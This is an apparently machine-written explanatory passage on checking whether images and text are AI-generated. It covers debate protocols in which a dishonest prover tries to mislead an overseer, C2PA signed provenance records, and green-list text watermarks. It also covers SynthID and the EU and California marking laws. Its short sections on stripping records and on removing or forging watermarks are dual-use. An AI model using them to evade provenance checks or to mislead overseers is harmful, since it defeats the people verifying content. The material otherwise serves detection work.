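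Suppose a dishonest prover divides the possible factors of a number into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. If exactly one does and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each range a 1% chance of containing it. The prover can't reliably find a range where that estimate is badly wrong, so he gains little by making the argument confusing.

An honest prover can win only if her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, however those errors are related to one another,

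$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A small $\rho$ means that unlikely errors in the subclaims can't make an error in the conclusion very likely. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and $\rho$ is 4. In general, if a share $m$ of the subclaims supports a majority verdict,

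$$\rho = \frac{m}{m-\tfrac{1}{2}}.$$

The next table applies their definition to the earlier cases of 10,000 patches, treating each patch as one subclaim.

| Claim about the image | Patches that support it | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| At least one patch has a flaw, and one does | 1 patch | 1 |
| Most patches favour "generated" (redundant evidence) | 93% | 2.2 |
| Most patches favour "generated" (thin evidence) | 51% | 51 |
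| No patch has a flaw, and none does | 100% | 10,000 |

Thin evidence is much less stable than redundant evidence because changing about 2% of the supporting patches removes the majority. The claim that no patch has a flaw is even less stable, since being wrong about a single patch would make it false. Arguing patch by patch that a picture is authentic is therefore the same kind of argument as claiming that no range contains a factor.

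The theorem still holds when $\rho$ is 51, but its guarantee is very weak. The honest prover's expected reward is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels in the argument. With two levels, this lower bound is 1/64 when $\rho$ is 4 and about 1/133,000 when $\rho$ is 51.

The debaters can't avoid the levels by considering all 10,000 patches at once, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level. If they use groups of nine instead, a group will often split 5 to 4 when the evidence is thin, so changing one patch reverses its result and $\rho$ is 5. Four levels of such groups cover 6,561 patches, but the guaranteed reward is only 1/3,125. If every group split at least 7 to 2, the guarantee would be about 1/69.

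Voting also discards information about how strongly each patch favours one side. A majority vote over all 10,000 patches would be wrong about 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the sum.

The protocol needs stability only to accept true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can still defeat false claims without stability, using computing effort comparable to the prover's. The protocol may therefore reject a correct verdict of "generated" when the evidence is thin, so an overseer shouldn't take a rejection as a sign that the picture is authentic. Their results are about idealised debaters, and they leave experiments with language models to future work.

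They argue that it is reasonable to distrust arguments that depend so precisely on many uncertain parts. The phone software in the earlier example supports this view, because shifting every score by 0.05 reverses the verdict even though it changes which side a patch favours in only about 2% of cases.

In that dispute, the debaters would do better to argue about the phone than about individual patches. One could claim that its authentic photographs have an average patch score of 0, and the other that the average is 0.05. Suppose the patches have the slight correlation of 0.001 from the earlier example. A photograph's average score then has a standard deviation of about 0.033 across authentic photographs, so 11 of them would give the phone's average with a standard error of about 0.01. The two claims differ by five times that amount, so an overseer could decide between them using the average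 scores of those 11 photographs, without seeing the disputed picture.

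## Provenance records and watermarks

Cameras and generators leave the traces described in earlier sections by accident, so an overseer has to learn from test files what they mean. The maker of a file can also leave evidence on purpose, by attaching a provenance record or adding a watermark. A provenance record is a signed statement of the file's origin and editing history. A watermark is a hidden pattern that someone with the right key or detector can find.

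### How a signed record works

The main standard for provenance records is *Content Credentials*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The standard calls a record a manifest and the separate statements inside it assertions. One assertion might name the camera, and another might list a crop and a colour correction.

Hashes tie these statements to the file. A hash function $H$ turns any data into a short number, 256 bits long in a common version, and changing a single bit of the data gives an unrelated number. The camera or editing program first hashes the bytes of the picture $F$, leaving out those that hold the record, and stores the result as an assertion. It then hashes every assertion, lists the hashes in a claim $C$, and signs the claim with a private key:

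$$a_1 = H(F), \qquad C = \big(H(a_1),\dots,H(a_m)\big), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private}}(C).$$

If someone changes one pixel, the picture no longer matches $a_1$. If they replace $a_1$ with the new hash, it no longer matches the claim, and if they change the claim too, the signature $\sigma$ fails. According to imgkey's unofficial guide, *C2PA Manifest Structure*, this list of hashes makes tampering evident.

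To check a record, software tests the signature with the signer's public key and recomputes the hashes. C2PA also lists checks on the time-stamp, on whether the signer's credential is still valid, and on the records of any earlier files used to make this one. Software can do all of this from the file's bytes, without anyone looking at the picture.

An overseer without the disputed file can do most of the checking herself if she has the provenance record and the file's hash. Someone she trusts should compute the hash from the file, because a dishonest helper could copy the expected value from the record.

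### What a valid record proves

A valid provenance record shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the record's statements about the file's exact bytes. Whether the statements are true depends on the signer. According to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), the signature comes from the vendor of the software or hardware that made the record. A photographer who wants to put her name to a picture has to add a separate identity assertion.

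The record also can't show that a caption is true. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged accident, or of a screen displaying a generated picture. In both cases the record shows only that the camera took the photograph, as a sensor-noise match would.

A time-stamp can settle some questions that detectors can't. C2PA's implementation guidance describes a type of record that serves as "proof of existence" at a trusted time. If a trusted time-stamp shows that a photograph existed in 2019, a generator released in 2026 can't have made it. The time-stamp gives only the latest possible date of creation, because anyone can time-stamp an old picture today.

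### When a platform strips the record

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, point out that software often strips provenance metadata by accident and that anyone can remove it deliberately. Even if a platform keeps the record, shrinking the picture changes its bytes, so the file no longer matches the hash in the record. A failed match shows that the file changed after signing, which could mean forgery or an ordinary upload.

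The standard therefore also allows a looser link. imgkey's *Hard Bindings vs Soft Bindings* contrasts the exact hash, a hard binding, with a soft binding, which is a watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance. A soft binding survives moderate changes, and software can use it to find a stored copy of the lost record. But that record describes the original file, and someone may have altered the picture since. The overseer should ask for the original and have someone compare it with the picture being checked.

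A platform could instead sign a new record that lists the original as its source. The overseer would then have to trust the platform's statement that it only resized the picture.

### A watermark made of word choices

A watermark is part of the content, so it survives when a platform strips the metadata. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one made entirely of word choices. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Before each choice, software uses the previous token and a fixed rule, which can include a secret key, to label a random fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary "green". It then adds a constant $\delta$ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any non-green token by $e^{\delta}$.

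With $\delta = 2$, the factor is about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model will pick the green one 88% of the time. If the model assigns "Obama" a 99.9% probability after "Barack", and "Obama" isn't green, it will still write "Obama" at least 99% of the time. The watermark therefore changes the text mainly where several words are plausible.

A writer who doesn't know the key should use green words at the rate $\gamma$, whatever her style, because the key picks them at random. If $G$ of $T$ tokens are green, the number of standard deviations above the expected count is

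$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The next table treats each word as one token and marks half the vocabulary. In both texts, 65% of the words are green.

| Green words | $z$ | Chance of a count this high without a watermark | The same chance, calculated exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 of 200 | 4.24 | about 1 in 90,000 | about 1 in 75,000 |
| 13 of 20 | 1.34 | about 1 in 11 | about 1 in 8 |

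The third column uses the normal distribution to approximate the exact figures, which come from the binomial distribution. The count follows the binomial distribution in unmarked text, as *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) sets out. The gap between the approximate and exact figures can be much larger for extreme counts. For 28 green tokens out of 36, where 9 would be expected by chance, Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a probability of about 1 in 17 trillion, but the exact figure is about 1 in 22 billion. Both are overwhelming evidence against chance, but an overseer should ask for the exact figure.

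### Why no sentence proves the watermark

If the 200 words form ten sentences of 20 words each, an unmarked text has about a 76% chance of containing at least one sentence with 13 or more green words, so quoting the greenest sentence doesn't show that a text is watermarked. In a watermarked text where 65% of words are green on average, about one sentence in eight has ten or fewer green words, which is no more than the average unmarked sentence has.

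Likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. If watermarked text averages 65% green words, each green word multiplies the odds of a watermark by 1.3 and each other word multiplies them by 0.7. Together, the 20 words multiply the odds by only 2.5, while the 200 words multiply them by about 9,300. The evidence is spread thinly across many words, as it was across the 10,000 weak patches in the earlier example.

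But anyone with the text and the key can recompute the total. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that this doesn't require access to the language model. An overseer without the text can ask two people to count separately, as with the Federalist Papers. With a watermark, nobody has to study a writer's habits first.

The known chance distribution holds only if each counted word comes from a separate random draw. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the full name 40 times gains 40 green words from one draw. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated word pair only once.

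Predictable text causes the opposite error, a missed watermark. In a test of 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green and $\delta = 2$, an average of 159.5 tokens were green. The $z$ score was above 4 in 98.4% of the passages, a level unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. The missed passages were mostly predictable ones, such as text the model had memorised, and the test missed none of the 375 least predictable passages. *BiMark* (2025) explains that the p-value gives the rate of false alarms, but the rate of misses depends on the text.

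Checking for a watermark is harder for outsiders without the key, because they have to prompt the model repeatedly and look for patterns in its choices. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) warns that such a test may not distinguish a watermark from the model's own preference for certain words. A positive result is therefore weaker evidence than a count made with the key.

### SynthID

SynthID is Google's family of watermarks for images, sound and text. For images, Gowal and colleagues trained one neural network to make changes too slight for people to notice and another to detect them. Training included cropped, compressed and otherwise altered copies so the mark would survive ordinary use. Google adds the mark after a generator finishes the image, so the same system works with any generator. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

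The image detector has no chance distribution that anyone can derive in advance, because its score comes from a neural network. Gowal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that calculations based on assumed distributions can mislead. They recommend comparing the disputed image $x$ with $n$ unmarked images:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of unmarked images that score at least as high as } x}{n+1}.$$

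With 9,999 unmarked images, $p$ can't be lower than 1 in 10,000, however high the score. Matching the 1 in 90,000 from the text example would take about 90,000 unmarked images. As with any other detector, these images should also resemble the disputed one. A similar calculation with marked images shows whether the score is unusually low for a marked image, and the system can decline to answer when the two results leave the case unclear.

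The published error rates are for SynthID-O, a version for Google's partners. Gowal and colleagues tested it on 10,000 images with 30 kinds of everyday alteration. At the threshold they used, the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images on average under the strongest alterations.

| Alterations | Marked images detected |
|---|---|
| All kinds, at random strengths | 99.98% |
| All kinds, at full strength | 99.72% |
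| Several combined, at full strength | 98.06% |

The best competing system detected 90.62% at random strengths. These tests are Google's own and don't cover deliberate attacks. A detection at this threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 in favour of a SynthID-O mark, but the base rate still matters in a large queue.

The mark can also carry a 136-bit message, for instance to identify the generator. After random alterations, SynthID-O read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If errors in different bits were independent, only about 57% of messages would be read without error. Errors probably cluster in badly damaged images, and storing the message with redundancy would help. Even so, an overseer should ask for separate error rates for detecting the mark and for identifying the generator.

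For sound, SynthID converts the recording into a spectrogram, adds a faint pattern and converts it back to audio. For text, the language model draws several candidate words, and a tournament picks one using random scores that depend on a key and the preceding words. In the simplest version, two different candidates each have an even chance of being marked, and a marked word beats an unmarked one, so the winner is marked three times in four, compared with half the time in ordinary text. If both candidates are the same word, the tournament changes nothing. The detector adds up the scores over the passage, so the evidence is again spread across the whole signal. Gowal and colleagues' error rates cover only images and don't apply to sound or text.

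### Highlighted portions and partial copying

Google's SynthID Detector can also highlight the parts of a file most likely to contain the watermark. Each highlight is based on less data than a result for the whole file, and the software picked it by searching the file.

Searching for a watermarked passage can give stronger evidence than testing the whole file. Suppose a student copies 200 words from a watermarked model into a 2,000-word essay, and 80% of the copied words and half of the others are green. The whole essay has about 1,060 green words, which gives a $z$ of 2.7, while the copied passage alone gives 8.5. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes that detection needs a long enough stretch of text that is the watermarked model's output or close to it.

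But the essay contains 1,801 overlapping stretches of 200 words. If the software highlights any stretch with a $z$ above 4, the chance of a false highlight somewhere in an unmarked essay could be as high as about 5%, compared with 3 in 100,000 for a single stretch. A $z$ of 8.5 would easily remain convincing after correcting for the number of stretches tested, but one of 4.2 would not. To judge a highlight, an overseer needs to know how long the highlighted stretch is, how many stretches the software tested, and how often it highlights anything in unmarked files.

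Text without a highlight may still have come from an AI system, perhaps one with no watermark. In images, a highlight may cover more than the AI changed, for example when an editing service watermarks the whole finished picture, including the original background.

### Removal and forgery

Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Heavy editing can weaken any watermark. The strictest version of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' text watermark bans all tokens that aren't green. They estimate that removing it from a long text requires changing at least about a quarter of the tokens.

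A forger may also want to add a watermark to a genuine file, for example to discredit a real photograph as AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the provider store fingerprints of the images it generates, and attribute an image to its generator only if the image contains the right watermark and matches a stored fingerprint. An overseer who has to rely on a watermark in a serious dispute should ask the provider for the fingerprint check as well.

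### Marking laws in the EU and California

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated or manipulated content in a machine-readable format, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give 2 August 2026 as the date Article 50 starts to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then gave systems already on the market extra time.

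The *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) is narrower. It applies to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and its disclosure duties do not cover text, according to National Law Review.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, video, sound and text | Images, video and sound |
| Main duties | Machine-readable marking | A hidden disclosure, the option of a visible one, and a free detection tool |
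| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Extra time | Until 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August | None for these providers |

Neither law specifies a single watermark. In the EU, a voluntary code calls for providers to combine several layers of machine-readable marking, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*. Fines for breaking the marking rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

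California's free tools will help overseers, but each provider's tool is only required to recognise that provider's content. Someone who doesn't know which generator to suspect may have to try many tools, and each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm.

Large platforms must detect standard provenance data from 1 January 2027, according to the bill's digest in BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. Makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users include a hidden disclosure in what they record, if the device is first produced for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028.

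### Why a missing mark proves little

These laws leave many generated files without a mark. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the EU doesn't require providers to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August 2026. California's rules don't cover small services, and a forger can use a generator whose maker ignores both laws. Someone may also have removed a file's mark or record.

Suppose a detector performs as well as SynthID-O did in Google's tests, and a fifth of the generated pictures in an overseer's queue carry the watermark it looks for. Finding no watermark then favours authenticity by only 1.25 to 1. If nine tenths carried it, the same result would favour authenticity by about 10 to 1. But if the question is whether a careful forger made the picture with a generator that adds no watermark, the ratio is about 1 to 1, however good the detector is.

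A missing provenance record is weak evidence that a file was AI-generated. Many genuine photographs come from cameras that don't sign their files, and others lose their records when people share them.
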